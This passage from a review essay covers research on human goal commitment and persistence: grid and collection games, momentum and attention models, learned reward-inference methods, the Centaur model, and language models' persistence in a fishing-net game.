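The same children also took an attention test. They saw two cartoon animals, one after the other, and had to press one button if a dog was followed by a cat and another button for any other pair. When a duck came first, children who remembered it knew the answer before the second animal appeared, while those who waited and reacted to a cat tended to press the wrong button. Children who were better at using the first animal also chose more old dots (r = 0.40), and the relationship held after Zhai and colleagues controlled for age (r = 0.32).

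They conclude that committing to a plan probably depends on this ability to keep a goal in mind and prepare for what comes next. If so, commitment develops years after infants begin to understand other people's intentions. The correlation could also have a simpler explanation. New objects attract attention, and children who resist them will choose more old dots whether or not they have planned their next move.

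### Playing alone and near other people

All the adults in the 2023 laboratory experiments played alone. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment* (2025), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues repeated the first experiment with people playing alone and then tried three social settings. Each had 50 participants.

In one setting, participants came in pairs, went to separate rooms and believed they could see each other's moves, but were actually watching the reward-maximising model, which did not respond to their moves. In another, two people shared a game and watched each other's figures. The experimenters told both groups that the players could not affect each other and that it did not matter if they chose the same restaurant. In the last setting, someone sat behind the participant and read a book. The table shows what happened in the round with the engineered drift, and whether people generally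 took longer to reveal their choice than those who played alone.

| Setting | Kept to first choice | Extra steps, on average | Revealed choice later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 56% | 1.24 | comparison group |
| Beside a software agent they took for a person | 88% | 1.88 | yes |
| Beside another person | 92% | 2.48 | yes, by more |
| With a passive observer | 86% | 1.88 | no |

The figure for people playing alone fell from 70% in 2023 to 56%. That drop, from 35 to 28 people out of 50, could easily be due to chance. But 56% by itself is also hard to distinguish from the 50% expected if people had no preference after the drift. The two experiments combined give 63 of 100, which would rarely happen by chance if the true split were even.

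Cheng and colleagues compare the 56% with the first nine rounds, in which only 1.8% of journeys ended at the worse restaurant. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because in most of those rounds the restaurant a player first approached was still the better choice after the drift, so even a player who never reconsidered would usually have ended at the better one. A fairer baseline would come from new players who start at the drifted position and have not yet chosen a restaurant.

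The increase when another person is present is much larger than the drop between the two experiments. When two players share a map, part of the increase could come from one player wanting to keep out of the other's way. If the other player is heading for the nearer restaurant, she has a reason to go back to her first choice. This cannot explain the 86% with a passive observer, who had no figure on the map.

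People tended to go to different restaurants from each other, even though they had no need to. Those who played alongside the software agent finished at a different restaurant from the agent in 70% of rounds, and pairs of people finished at different restaurants in 66%. When the agent revealed its choice first, people went elsewhere in 71% of rounds. In the 29 rounds when the person revealed their choice first, the figure was 55%, close to chance. Cheng and colleagues compare this to a car park, where most drivers leave a space to someone already heading for it.

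These rounds also show when people give up an intention. When the person and the agent revealed their choices at different times, in about 97% of rounds the person finished at the restaurant they had first moved towards. When both revealed the same restaurant at the same time, this fell to 77%. The changing-goal version of inverse planning would not predict this drop, because such a clash does not affect the probability it gives to a change of goal.

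### Saving the effort of rethinking

Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations for why people commit to a goal in games where commitment gains them nothing. One is Bratman's point that people have less to think about once they have settled on a plan. After a drift, a player who keeps to her first restaurant does not have to plan a new journey. On the path that leads to one restaurant, she can stop thinking about the other. In the dot game, a player can follow a plan she has already made.

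Several results cast doubt on this explanation. Some of the grids were empty, so finding a route took very little thought. Cheng and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chu and Schulz with even simpler choices, in which adults and children aged four to six saw cartoons and picked one of two good deeds, such as helping a hungry kitten or a lost one. Participants tended to stick to their choice even after it became the more demanding of the two.

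Bratman's account of habits partly answers this. A habit of not reconsidering can save effort over a lifetime even if it saves none on an empty grid, and people may bring the habit into the laboratory. This answer works for goal perseverance, but self-binding is harder to explain, because a player has to study the map to find out which path closes off a restaurant, and picking a path at random would be easier. Someone who chose a restaurant by coin toss and never reconsidered would show goal perseverance but would have no reason to avoid the open path.

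The timing of the bias towards one path is also hard to explain by limited thinking. People who reached the crossroad later showed more of the bias. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, point out that if limited thinking were the cause, these people should have shown less, since they had more time to work out the best policy. People who faced the crossroad at once preferred the path that left them with more to think about.

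### Being readable to others

The second explanation is that commitment makes people easier to predict, which helps them cooperate. On this view, people learn to make their intentions clear to others and then keep doing so when they are alone. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues call this the "social inner eye" hypothesis in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self*.

The 2022 paper models this idea with a simulated player who starts without a goal and moves to maximise the average reward from the two restaurants. An imagined observer uses inverse planning to infer from her moves how likely she is to want each restaurant. Once the two probabilities differ by more than 8 percentage points, the player picks one restaurant as her goal at random, weighted by those probabilities, and ignores the other's reward.

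From then on, she also earns a bonus for moves that make her goal obvious. For a player committed to restaurant A, the bonus for entering a square is

bonus = P(square | goal A) / [P(square | goal A) + P(square | goal B)],

and the total reward is the reward for reaching A plus α times the bonus. The number α sets how much she cares about being readable.

Suppose the player reaches a crossroads where one path (the closed path) leads only to A and the other (the open path) leads to both restaurants. Someone who wants A takes each path with probability 0.5, and someone who wants B always takes the open path. The bonus is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0) = 1 for the closed path and 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3 for the open path. She therefore prefers the closed path, even though both are equally short.

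Cheng and colleagues fitted α and the 8-point threshold to the students' choices at the crossroads. Across the five conditions, the model's choices correlated with the students' at 0.98, which is less impressive than it sounds because two adjustable values were fitted to only five points. The engineered drift is a better test because it wasn't used in the fitting. There, the model returned to its first choice 90% of the time, compared with 95% for people. Its designers built in the imagined observer, the threshold and the bonus by hand, so the model shows that this mechanism could produce the behaviour, but not that people use it.

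The model does not produce commitment avoidance. The online participants avoided the closed path, whereas the model maximises reward before it has a goal and favours neither path. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people who have not made up their minds try not to signal a commitment. That seems plausible, but the explanation needs a further rule that makes uncommitted players avoid moves that reveal a goal.

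Other people find human routes easier to read than those of a plain reward-maximiser. In the 2022 study, sixty adults watched journeys by people, by the model with the imagined observer or by the reward-maximiser, and judged where each figure was going. After eight steps, they gave the true destination an average probability of 0.73 for human journeys, 0.75 for the imagined-observer model and 0.66 for the reward-maximiser. This is limited support for the theory, because a path that leads to only one restaurant reveals the destination whatever the player's reason for taking it. Readability could therefore be a by-product of self-binding.

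The best evidence for a social explanation is that perseverance rose from 56% when people were alone to between 86% and 92% when someone else was present. However, if people wanted their intentions to be easy to read, an observer should have made them reveal their choice sooner. A passive observer made no difference to the timing, and another player made them reveal it later. Cheng and colleagues propose that people first hold back while they settle who will go where, then stick to their choice. That explains the delay in shared games, but it implies that people value being consistent more than being easy to read from the start.

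Outside these games, an audience can have the opposite effect. *When intentions go public* (2009), published in *Psychological Science*, describes four experiments on intentions linked to a person's identity, such as a law student's intention to read law journals regularly. It reports that people acted on such intentions less intensively when others had noticed them, and that this held for people strongly committed to the identity. The findings do not contradict each other, because keeping to a restaurant for a few more seconds in front of someone is very different from keeping up a course of reading. They suggest that an assistant should not assume that people will carry out a plan just because they have announced it.

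If commitment helps people predict one another, observers should also rely on it. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *People Expect Others to Plan with Consistency to Intention*, tested this in two experiments and concluded that people expect others to plan consistently with their intentions when desires conflict. The work is a conference poster, so it is preliminary. An assistant built on this expectation would have predicted the right restaurant for most players after the engineered drift in the 2023 experiment.

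### How much better must the alternative be?

To decide whether to mention Seville to the traveller with plans for Lisbon, an assistant needs to know her threshold for reconsidering. The dot game allows a rough estimate of this kind of threshold because the distances to the dots varied. In the fitted curve, the average player prefers the old dot until it is almost one step further away than the new one.

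After the engineered drift in the 2023 experiment, by contrast, most players took two extra steps to reach the goal they had first chosen. They had already started moving towards it, which may have strengthened their commitment, but the games differ in other ways too. The drift experiment tested only one detour length, so it cannot show how long a detour people would accept.

Even a large estimate in steps would be weak evidence about how firmly people stick to holiday plans. Going back to the first restaurant took only two extra key presses, and someone who hardly cares about two steps may keep going because changing course isn't worth the bother. The laboratory bonus was 5 yuan, less than a dollar, and everyone received it. Most of the adults were students at one Chinese university. The maps also had no sub-goals, so the experiments test whether plans are stable and, in the dot game, whether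 people plan ahead, but not whether plans are nested.

Another limit on the conclusions is that the comparison model can change goals without penalty. A reward-maximiser with a switching penalty of more than two steps would also return to its first restaurant after the drift. Cheng and colleagues have good evidence that people do not behave like a model that weighs both restaurants afresh at every step, but their goal perseverance result cannot show whether the difference comes from an intention or from a penalty for changing goals. Self-binding is more informative on this question because players preferred one path over another before any drift had given them a reason to switch.

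## Collection games that measure persistence with a goal

The restaurant experiments tested only one length of detour. To find out how much better an alternative must be before someone changes course, researchers need alternatives of many values, which two later games provide. In both, a player collects items over many rounds while better offers come and go. In one game she loses all her progress if she changes goals, while in the other she keeps it.

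### Filling a net

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, asked 30 adults to play a game in which they filled fishing nets. On each trial, three bars showed how much octopus, crab and fish was on offer. The player chose one animal, and the amount shown went into her net. A net could hold only one kind, so a player who had been collecting crab and then chose fish lost all her crab. She earned £0.25 for each full net and nothing for an unfinished one. The game ended after a set number of trials, so players who filled nets in fewer trials earned more.

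The offers drifted from trial to trial and occasionally jumped. A player collecting crab might have reason to switch animals if the crab offer collapsed, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or if another animal became plentiful, which they call temptation.

Suppose a player's net holds 40 units and already contains 24 of crab. If the crab offer falls to 2 units a trial, she needs eight more trials to fill the net. If fish is offered at 8 units a trial, she can start over and fill the net in five, so she should switch even though she loses the crab. If the crab offer had fallen only to 4 units a trial, she would need four more trials and should stay with crab.

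This calculation assumes that the offers stay the same. A better strategy accounts for how they might change, and Holton and colleagues approximated the best such strategy with a tree-search model. For each animal, the model simulates many possible futures using the game's statistics. It then picks the animal that fills the net in the fewest trials on average. It predicted people's choices better than three simpler models, which took the largest offer, maximised the net's contents after the current trial, or assumed that the current offers would last. People evidently looked ahead, but they abandoned their nets less readily than the model did.

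### The indifference point

To measure this reluctance, Holton and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's choices. If x is the number of trials that the tree-search model expects her to save by switching, then

P(switch) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ · x))).

The indifference point, −β₀/β₁, is the value of x at which a player is as likely to switch as to stay. For an optimal player it is zero, because she favours switching as soon as it saves any time. A player with β₀ = −3 and β₁ = 1 has an indifference point of 3. She switches 5% of the time when switching saves nothing, half the time when it saves three trials, and 88% of the time when it saves five.

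Someone who chooses carelessly has a low β₁, but her indifference point can still be zero. The measure therefore separates a bias towards staying from noise. The single engineered drift used to measure goal perseverance on a grid could not separate the two.

All 30 participants had indifference points above zero. Holton and colleagues call this goal commitment, though the indifference point measures only persistence. A fixed penalty for switching would also raise the indifference point, but by the same amount however full the net was. Participants instead became more reluctant to switch as their nets filled (p = 0.022), even after accounting for the smaller amount left to collect.

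### Attention to the current goal

After a first session in a brain scanner, participants played another 100 trials with an extra task before each choice. The three animals appeared in random places for half a second, and participants clicked where each had been. They knew their accuracy would not affect the offers. They located the animal they were collecting faster and more accurately than the other two. Their accuracy for that animal improved the longer they had been collecting it, but stayed the same for the others. Participants with a larger advantage for the current animal tended to have higher indifference points (r = 0.50), although the two measures came from different sessions.

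Their decisions showed a similar pattern. As a net filled up, frustration and temptation both had less influence on whether people left, but temptation's influence fell faster. Holton and colleagues conclude that pursuing a goal narrows attention to it. A player can still respond when her own goal fails, but she gives less weight to a better one, even though she can see all three bars.

The correlation does not show which comes first. A player who intends to keep collecting crab has a reason to look for the crab symbol, so her persistence might direct her attention rather than result from it.

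Between decisions, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, rose with progress towards a full net. People with a stronger signal had higher indifference points (r = 0.46) and a larger attention advantage (r = 0.48).

To test whether the region contributes to persistence, Holton and colleagues gave the game to people with brain damage and analysed the results of 23. In four, the damage included the spot that the scans had identified. These four patients' average indifference point was 3.8 lower than the other patients' and 3.0 lower than that of healthy people of similar age. A separate search across the whole brain linked reduced persistence only to damage in the vmPFC. It identified five patients, including the same four.

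Those five needed 0.76 fewer trials per net than the other patients. They did slightly better than the healthy group, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Their choices were no more random than other people's, and the tree-search model still described those choices best, so they seem to have kept the ability to judge when to leave. With so few patients, the size of the effect is uncertain. The result supports a role for the vmPFC in persistence but does not establish that the region works by directing attention.

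### Effort and time already spent

The fishing-net result looks like a sunk-cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of money, time or effort that one has already spent and cannot get back. A reward-maximiser considers only future costs and rewards. The crab in a half-full net represents past effort, but it also reduces the work still to do. The tree-search model takes this into account, so only persistence greater than the model's could be a sunk-cost effect.

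Psychologists have often studied sunk costs with short hypothetical stories, such as one about whether to attend a concert. *On the Low Reliability of Sunk Cost Vignettes* questions whether different stories measure the same tendency. Games with real choices avoid this problem but have a different one.

In an earlier experiment, people, rats and mice waited for rewards and could give up at any time. The longer they had waited, the more likely they were to stay until the end, even when the remaining wait was the same. *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (Ott, Masset and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent who ignores past costs can produce this pattern. Its example is an economist who queues for coffee and is keener on some days than on others.

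Suppose, with invented numbers, that she is keen on half the days, and on those days has a 10% chance of leaving the queue in any five minutes. On the other days, the chance is 50%. Her average chance of staying for the next five minutes is 70% when she joins the queue, 76% if she is still there after five minutes, and 81% after ten. The time she has spent never affects her decision. Keen days make up a larger share of the longer waits because she has already left on many of the other days. Statisticians call this attrition bias. Ott and colleagues built a simulated agent whose willingness to wait fluctuated at random, and it reproduced the published pattern without any sensitivity to time spent.

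Something similar could raise the indifference points in the fishing game. If a player preferred crab during one net and fish during another, she would stay longest with whichever she preferred at the time. This might explain part of the increase in persistence as nets filled up. It seems less likely to explain the whole bias, because every full net was worth the same and players had little reason to prefer one animal.

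*Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* reports that, in waiting games of this kind, subjects are sensitive to time spent mainly when they have accepted a poor offer and are correcting the mistake. If so, a model that adds a fixed bonus for each minute or unit of effort invested would describe people badly.

The most recent evidence for a sunk-cost effect concerns mental effort. In *Throwing good effort after bad*, Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026) asked people whether to invest in "projects" by solving arithmetic problems. Each project had a stated chance of success, and some required a second problem after the first. In the fitted results, a typical participant accepted a project with no previous investment about 75% of the time in the first experiment (36 people) and 62% in the second (89 people). When the participant had already solved an easy problem for the project,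 the acceptance rate was about 93% in both experiments.

The argument about the coffee queue applies here too. Participants faced a second problem only if they had agreed to the first, so the second decisions come disproportionately from moments when they felt like doing arithmetic. Bogdanov and colleagues also found that people who had solved a hard first problem were more willing to attempt a hard second one than people who had solved an easy first problem. Selection could contribute to this, since agreeing to a hard problem takes more willingness. Bogdanov and colleagues note that participants had spent more time and more effort by the second decision, which makes the two difficult to separate.

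One proposed explanation for the inconsistent results of earlier studies of mental effort is that participants chose between products and received something either way. In the project game, stopping meant losing everything already invested. The fishing game has the same feature, so a useful next test is whether people still persist when they lose nothing by leaving.

### Keeping progress after a switch

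Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025), in *Building momentum*, measured persistence with a goal using a game in which players collect tokens showing cats, hats or cars. Seven matching tokens make a suit, which earns ten points. Unfinished suits earn nothing, but players keep their tokens when they switch to another suit and can return later.

In each round, the player turns over one of three cards, each of which may yield one kind of token. The chances change after each block of 30 rounds. In an 80–20 block, the best kind of card yields a token 80% of the time and the other two 20% of the time. There are also 70–30 and 60–40 blocks. The best kind changes with every block, so a player who has nearly finished a set often finds that its tokens have become scarce. Players are told when a new block starts, but they have to discover which kind is now best. Each kind has two cards, which appear at random,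 so players can't persist with a goal just by picking the same picture.

When the fullest set was not of the best kind, the 44 players in the first experiment more often went for the fullest set, in every type of block. This preference grew with the difference in progress. A second experiment, with 49 players and different probabilities, gave the same result. In a third, Aenugu and O'Doherty told 67 players at the start of each block whether it was 80–20, 70–30 or 60–40, but not which kind was best. This weakened the preference but did not remove it.

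Players also tended to return to the fullest set after leaving it. A penalty for switching would make them slow to leave, but it would not make them return.

### When persistence is right

Choosing the fullest set can be sensible. If a card yields a token with probability p, a set that lacks n tokens takes n/p rounds to finish on average. In an 80–20 block, a set that lacks one token takes 5 rounds at p = 0.2, and a new set of seven takes 8.75 rounds at p = 0.8, so a player who wants her next reward soon should stay. If the current set lacks two tokens, it takes 10 rounds, so she should switch. The table gives the expected number of rounds for each type of block.

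| Block | Fresh set of the best kind | Old set, 1 missing | 2 missing | 3 missing | 4 missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–20 | 8.75 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| 70–30 | 10 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 10 | 13.3 |
| 60–40 | 11.7 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |

In a 60–40 block, finishing an old set is quicker even when it lacks four tokens. To find out how much of people's persistence was a mistake, Aenugu and O'Doherty therefore compared them with a simulated player, the prospective agent. It estimates the chance M of getting a token and multiplies the value of a reward by γ for every round of delay. Apart from a limit on how far ahead it looks, this gives a set with n missing tokens the value

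Q = [γM / (1 − γ(1 − M))]ⁿ.

With γ = 0.95, the setting at which the agent completed the most sets in the first experiment, an old set in an 80–20 block is worth 0.79 with one token missing and 0.63 with two. A fresh set of the best kind is worth 0.64. The agent therefore keeps the old set when one token is missing and switches when two are missing, which matches the simple calculation, though the second choice is very close.

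In the roughly 40% of rounds where the agent did not choose the fullest set, people still preferred it. They completed fewer sets than the agent, especially in blocks with large differences between the cards. In the 60–40 blocks, where persistence does little to reduce performance, their results were not reliably different from the agent's.

The prospective agent is a lenient standard because it aims for the next reward rather than the most rewards over the whole game. Since players keep their tokens, someone who leaves a set one token short can wait until that kind is the best again. In an 80–20 block, the missing token would take only 1.25 rounds on average. Over the 540 rounds of the first experiment, a player who always went for the best kind would collect the most tokens and usually finish the most sets. Completing an old set at poor odds makes sense mainly towards the end of the game.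 The fishing game is different because a player who leaves a net has no saved progress to return to.

### The momentum model

Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the bias by analogy with physics, in which an object's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. In their model, a goal's value depends on how much progress a person has made and how fast she has been making it:

Q = v · m + b.

Here m is the fraction of the set that she has collected, v is a learned estimate of her speed, and b is a learned baseline, without which an empty set would have no value. After each attempt, the model compares the goal's new value with its old one and adjusts both estimates:

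δ = γ · Q(new) − Q(old)

v ← v + α · δ · m

b ← b + α · δ.

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustments. When a token arrives, m goes up and v usually does too. When none arrives, m stays the same and v falls a little.

Suppose a player has five tokens out of seven, and her card's chance of yielding a token has just dropped from 80% to 20%. With v = 0.5, b = 0.1, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.2, one failed attempt lowers the value of her set by about 1.5%, and ten in a row lower it by 14%. If she instead tracked the chance of a token directly, with the same learning rate, ten failures would reduce her estimate from 0.8 to 0.09. Momentum therefore keeps her trying long after her prospects have worsened.

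The momentum model had four rivals:

- **Prospective:** values a set by the chance of getting a token and the number still missing. Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted its settings to each person, which allowed it to learn slowly or care too much about early rewards.
- **Hybrid:** combines the prospective value with one that considers only how close the set is to completion.
- **TD-persistence:** looks for the kind of card with the best chance of a token and tends to stay with it, ignoring how full the sets are.
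- **Simple reinforcement learning:** treats each token as a reward in itself and has no longer-term goals.

The first three and the momentum model all used the same rule for staying with a goal:

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c − k − β · A)).

A is the current goal's lead in value over the best alternative, c is a fixed switching cost, and k is a habit term that grows each time the player chooses the same goal. If reluctance to switch were enough to explain people's choices, c and k would capture it in every model, and adding momentum would not improve the fit.

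The momentum model fitted best in all four experiments. Compared only with TD-persistence, it better fitted 72% of players in the first experiment and 58% in the third, where players knew the type of block. The other 42% in the third experiment completed more sets, so they seem to have used this information to follow a better strategy.

The fit alone was not decisive, because simulated prospective and hybrid players also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well. To separate the models, the fourth experiment used sets of different sizes (four cats, six hats or eight cars). A player with two cats and six cars needs two more tokens to complete either set. The prospective model counts the missing tokens, while the momentum model uses the proportion collected, which is 50% for cats and 75% for cars. When fitted to the 39 players' choices, the prospective and hybrid models predicted a preference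 for cats, the smallest set, in every block, which the players did not show. The momentum model matched the players' choices more closely, but it did not reproduce their tendency to neglect hats when the differences between cards were small.

### When momentum costs little

The momentum rule misleads people in this game but may serve them well elsewhere, because it needs much less computation. It only updates a few running estimates, while the prospective agent has to estimate the chances for every goal and project them into the future.

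Aenugu and O'Doherty simulated both models, each with the settings that earned it the most. The two performed about equally well when the chances of getting tokens drifted gradually, but momentum did worse when the chances were reshuffled every 30 rounds. Recent progress is a good guide to the near future if conditions change slowly, and the original game was designed so that conditions did not change slowly.

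This gives some support to Bratman's idea that a habit of not reconsidering can be reasonable because of its long-run results. But the simulations show how well momentum can perform with ideal settings, which people may not have. Aenugu and O'Doherty also acknowledge that sudden changes of fortune are common in everyday life.

### Narrowed attention or accumulated value

The two explanations require different additions to a learned model of human goals. If attention explains persistence, the model needs a state that records the current goal and reduces the weight of alternatives. This state resembles the filter in Bratman's account, except that it is graded and lets an exceptional offer through. If momentum explains persistence, the model needs a value for each goal that carries over from past progress, whether or not the person has settled on that goal.

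This kind of value depends partly on luck. If two players try equally often for cats and one happens to get more tokens, the momentum model predicts that the luckier one will persist longer, even though her settled intention to collect cats need not be any stronger.

The difference also matters to an assistant helping the traveller plan her Lisbon trip. If planning has narrowed her attention, she may have given Seville little thought, and a reminder could change her mind. But she may consider Seville carefully and still decline if her progress has made the Lisbon trip more valuable to her.

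Each game provides some evidence for the explanation proposed for it. In the fishing game, alternatives lost influence faster than the current goal did. This fits narrowed attention, and momentum alone would not predict it. In the suits game, players returned to sets they had left, which is easier to explain if their value had carried over. Both processes may operate at once. Holton and colleagues did not fit a momentum model, and Aenugu and O'Doherty did not measure attention.

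Pointing out the best card to players while they are pursuing a nearly complete set could separate these explanations. If players had merely given that card too little attention, the bias should largely disappear. The third suits experiment came close to this test, but players knew only how good the best card was and still had to find it.

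## Learned models with no explicit representation of intention

If a designer builds the wrong explanation of persistence into a model of human goals, any of the model's inferences can be wrong. Some researchers avoid choosing an explanation by giving a general learning program many examples of behaviour and letting it find whatever patterns help predict people's goals or choices.

### The case for leaving intentions out

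When the traveller flies to Lisbon even though Seville has become the better bargain, she may like Lisbon more, or she may be sticking to a plan. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that an observer who sees only behaviour cannot in general separate what a person wants from how she turns wants into actions, even by favouring simple explanations. The observer has to assume something about how people act, or learn it from data that contain more than behaviour.

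Schwarzer and colleagues also cite results showing that a wrong assumption about how people act almost always produces a wrong reward function, and that with continuous movements even a tiny error in the assumption can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward. People depart from the standard model in many ways at once. They plan too little, slip, persist too long, and sometimes point at what they want without trying to get it. SIPS accounts for planning too little and the momentum model accounts for persisting too long, but no hand-built model accounts for all of these behaviors.

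A general learner might come to represent intentions without being designed to. If people who settle on a holiday in March usually keep to it in May, their records contain that regularity, and a program that predicts them well has to use it. The program would then in effect represent commitment, though none of its variables has that name. It could also learn regularities that no philosopher or psychologist has described. In machine learning, methods with few built-in assumptions have often overtaken hand-designed ones once they had enough data.

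### Learning the link from behaviour to reward

Supervised Reward Inference (SRI) is a direct application of this idea. Its training data cover many tasks. For each task there are recordings of someone's behaviour and a separate sample of situations labelled with their true rewards. One neural network, f, condenses the recordings into a short list of numbers. A second, g, takes this list together with any situation s and predicts the reward there. Training adjusts both networks to minimise the average of

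(g(s, f(recordings)) − true reward of s)².

The networks use recordings of a new person to produce a reward function, which a robot can then learn to maximise, and no part of this procedure describes how people plan.

An invented example shows how SRI could allow for commitment. The training data contain 100 travellers who chose Lisbon in March and flew there in May, after fares to Seville had fallen. By then, 70 of them would have gained 1 unit of reward by switching to Seville, and the other 30 would have lost 2. The program minimises squared error by predicting the average, which is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 in Seville's favour. It would infer that a new traveller with the same history slightly prefers Seville, although she flew to Lisbon. A model that assumes people maximise reward would infer that she prefers Lisbon. SRI can do this only if the recordings go back to March, because the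 early decision identifies her as someone who may be keeping to a plan.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, as the training data grow, SRI's predictions approach this kind of average, and that a robot maximising the average does as well as the evidence allows. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that new people behave like the people in the training data.

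Their main tests used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. A score of 1 means the arm ended at its goal, and a score of 0 means it got no closer. In one test, the demonstrators reached towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A robot trained on SRI's inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

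In another test, the demonstrators circled a point away from the goal. The table shows how the scores depended on the amount of training data.

| Training data | Reaching a point | Picking up and placing an object |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, 100 labelled situations each | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 each | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 tasks, 100 each | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 each | 0.93 | 0.78 |
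| True rewards, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.90 |

SRI handles consistent mistakes better than random ones. A demonstrator who always reaches for the spot opposite the goal reveals the goal as clearly as one who reaches for the goal itself. On an older benchmark with six kinds of biased demonstrator, a variant of SRI matched or beat a method that first learns how the demonstrator plans and then uses that to infer the goal. This supports the view that a separate model of planning can be unnecessary. However, the program in that benchmark was given what the demonstrator would do in every situation, which is information no observer of a person has.

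All these demonstrators were scripts, so the tests do not show whether SRI would discover commitment in people. A bigger obstacle is labelling how much outcomes are worth to people. An experimenter who pays a player for each full fishing net knows what filling it is worth to the player, at least in money. Nobody has a similar record for thousands of holidays, and asking people afterwards what their holidays were worth may not help if they come to like what they chose. Where labels were sparse, SRI sometimes inferred rewards that a robot could exploit without doing the task.

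SRI also returns a reward function, which describes what the traveller desires but not whether she has settled on anything. The same approach can predict other things, such as the goal itself or the best action. It could presumably learn to predict how good an offer must be before someone reconsiders, but researchers would have to collect examples of that. They would then be reintroducing intentions through the labels, because they would have to decide that commitment is worth recording.

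### Centaur

A model can learn to predict people's choices from records of what they did, without reward labels. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on such records, in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, covering about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. They then fine-tuned an existing language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to predict what each participant chose next. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained new ones amounting to 0.15% of the model's size.

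The main test used participants left out of the training data. Based on the reported scores, Centaur gave the choice a person actually made a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for the original Llama and 57% for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices better than Llama when a familiar task had a new story, when a gambling task had three options instead of the two in similar training tasks, and in tests of logical reasoning, which the training data did not include.

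Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its choices back into it. In a gambling task it earned 54.1 points, about as many as people (52.8), and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. In another task its runs covered the same range of learning strategies as people's, whereas a cruder model might have reproduced only the average participant.

Some researchers already use Centaur in place of participants. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) says that data from such models are often hard to distinguish from human behaviour, but recommends continually checking them against new human data. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports an attempt to develop theories from Centaur's simulated choices and test them on ten experiments with people. Participants in those experiments chose between pairs of options, so the results reveal little about how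 people pursue a goal over many steps.

### Patterns in earlier choices

Critics doubt that Centaur's predictions come from understanding the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) attribute much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the last one. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even when it was given no description of the task, but did worse than them in other tests where it was not given the participant's earlier choices.

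Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four when they removed the instructions, and on two when they deleted everything except the sequence of keys the participant had pressed. It also predicted people better than the specialised models when Liu and Ding replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. This last result is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks, because the participant's recorded answers plainly didn't follow the order, and Centaur was meant to predict the participant. Centaur does use the instructions, since it did better with the full instructions than in any of the altered versions.

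Repetition is a serious confound when studying persistence. Suppose a player picks the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then picks the right-hand one 45 times. A rule that she always repeats her last choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 later choices, but if the rule were used to simulate her play, it would never switch machines. Similarly, in the fishing-net game, a model could score well by predicting that people continue with their current animal, yet miss the trials on which they give up.

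*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compared how well Centaur predicts the next choice with how it behaves when it makes the choices itself. In one task, the better of two slot machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama did, but when it played alone it was slower to change machines, and in some runs it never changed. In a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, it more often kept using a rule after the rule had changed, and it also more often abandoned a rule that was still correct.

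Namazova and colleagues also tested Centaur on the gambling task where Binz and colleagues had reported that it matched people. They found that Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more choices left in which to use what it learned. The two findings are compatible because a player can earn about as much as people do without adapting to circumstances as they do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging a fine-tuned model requires carefully examining its training data.

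### Language models fill the fishing nets

Most experiments comparing language models with people set the goal in advance. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let models choose and change their goals. In one test, five models each played a text version of the fishing-net game 40 times. The table compares the models with the healthy adults in the original experiment. An indifference point above zero means staying too long, and one below zero means leaving too soon.

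| Player | Average indifference point (standard deviation) | Nets filled | Chose the best alternative when switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.17 (1.63) | 38.6 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.49 (0.53) | 39.0 | 97% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.67 (0.86) | 34.1 | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 4.55 (0.88) | 36.7 | 94% |
| Centaur | −1.68 (0.65) | 20.1 | 82% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 is missing because it abandoned a goal in only 10 of its 40 games, and only once in each, so its indifference point is in theory infinite. Gemini was close to people on all three measures. Centaur, the only one of the five trained to behave like participants in experiments, gave up nets too readily and filled about half as many as people did. It often gave answers that were not among the options, so the experimenters had to ask again, and this may explain part of its erratic play.

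The indifference point measures when a player leaves a goal, but not which goal she chooses next. Qwen3's average indifference point was not reliably different from people's, yet Qwen3 filled between four and five fewer nets per game. It also chose a worse alternative more often than people did, and Molinaro and colleagues conclude that its apparent persistence came from generally poor play.

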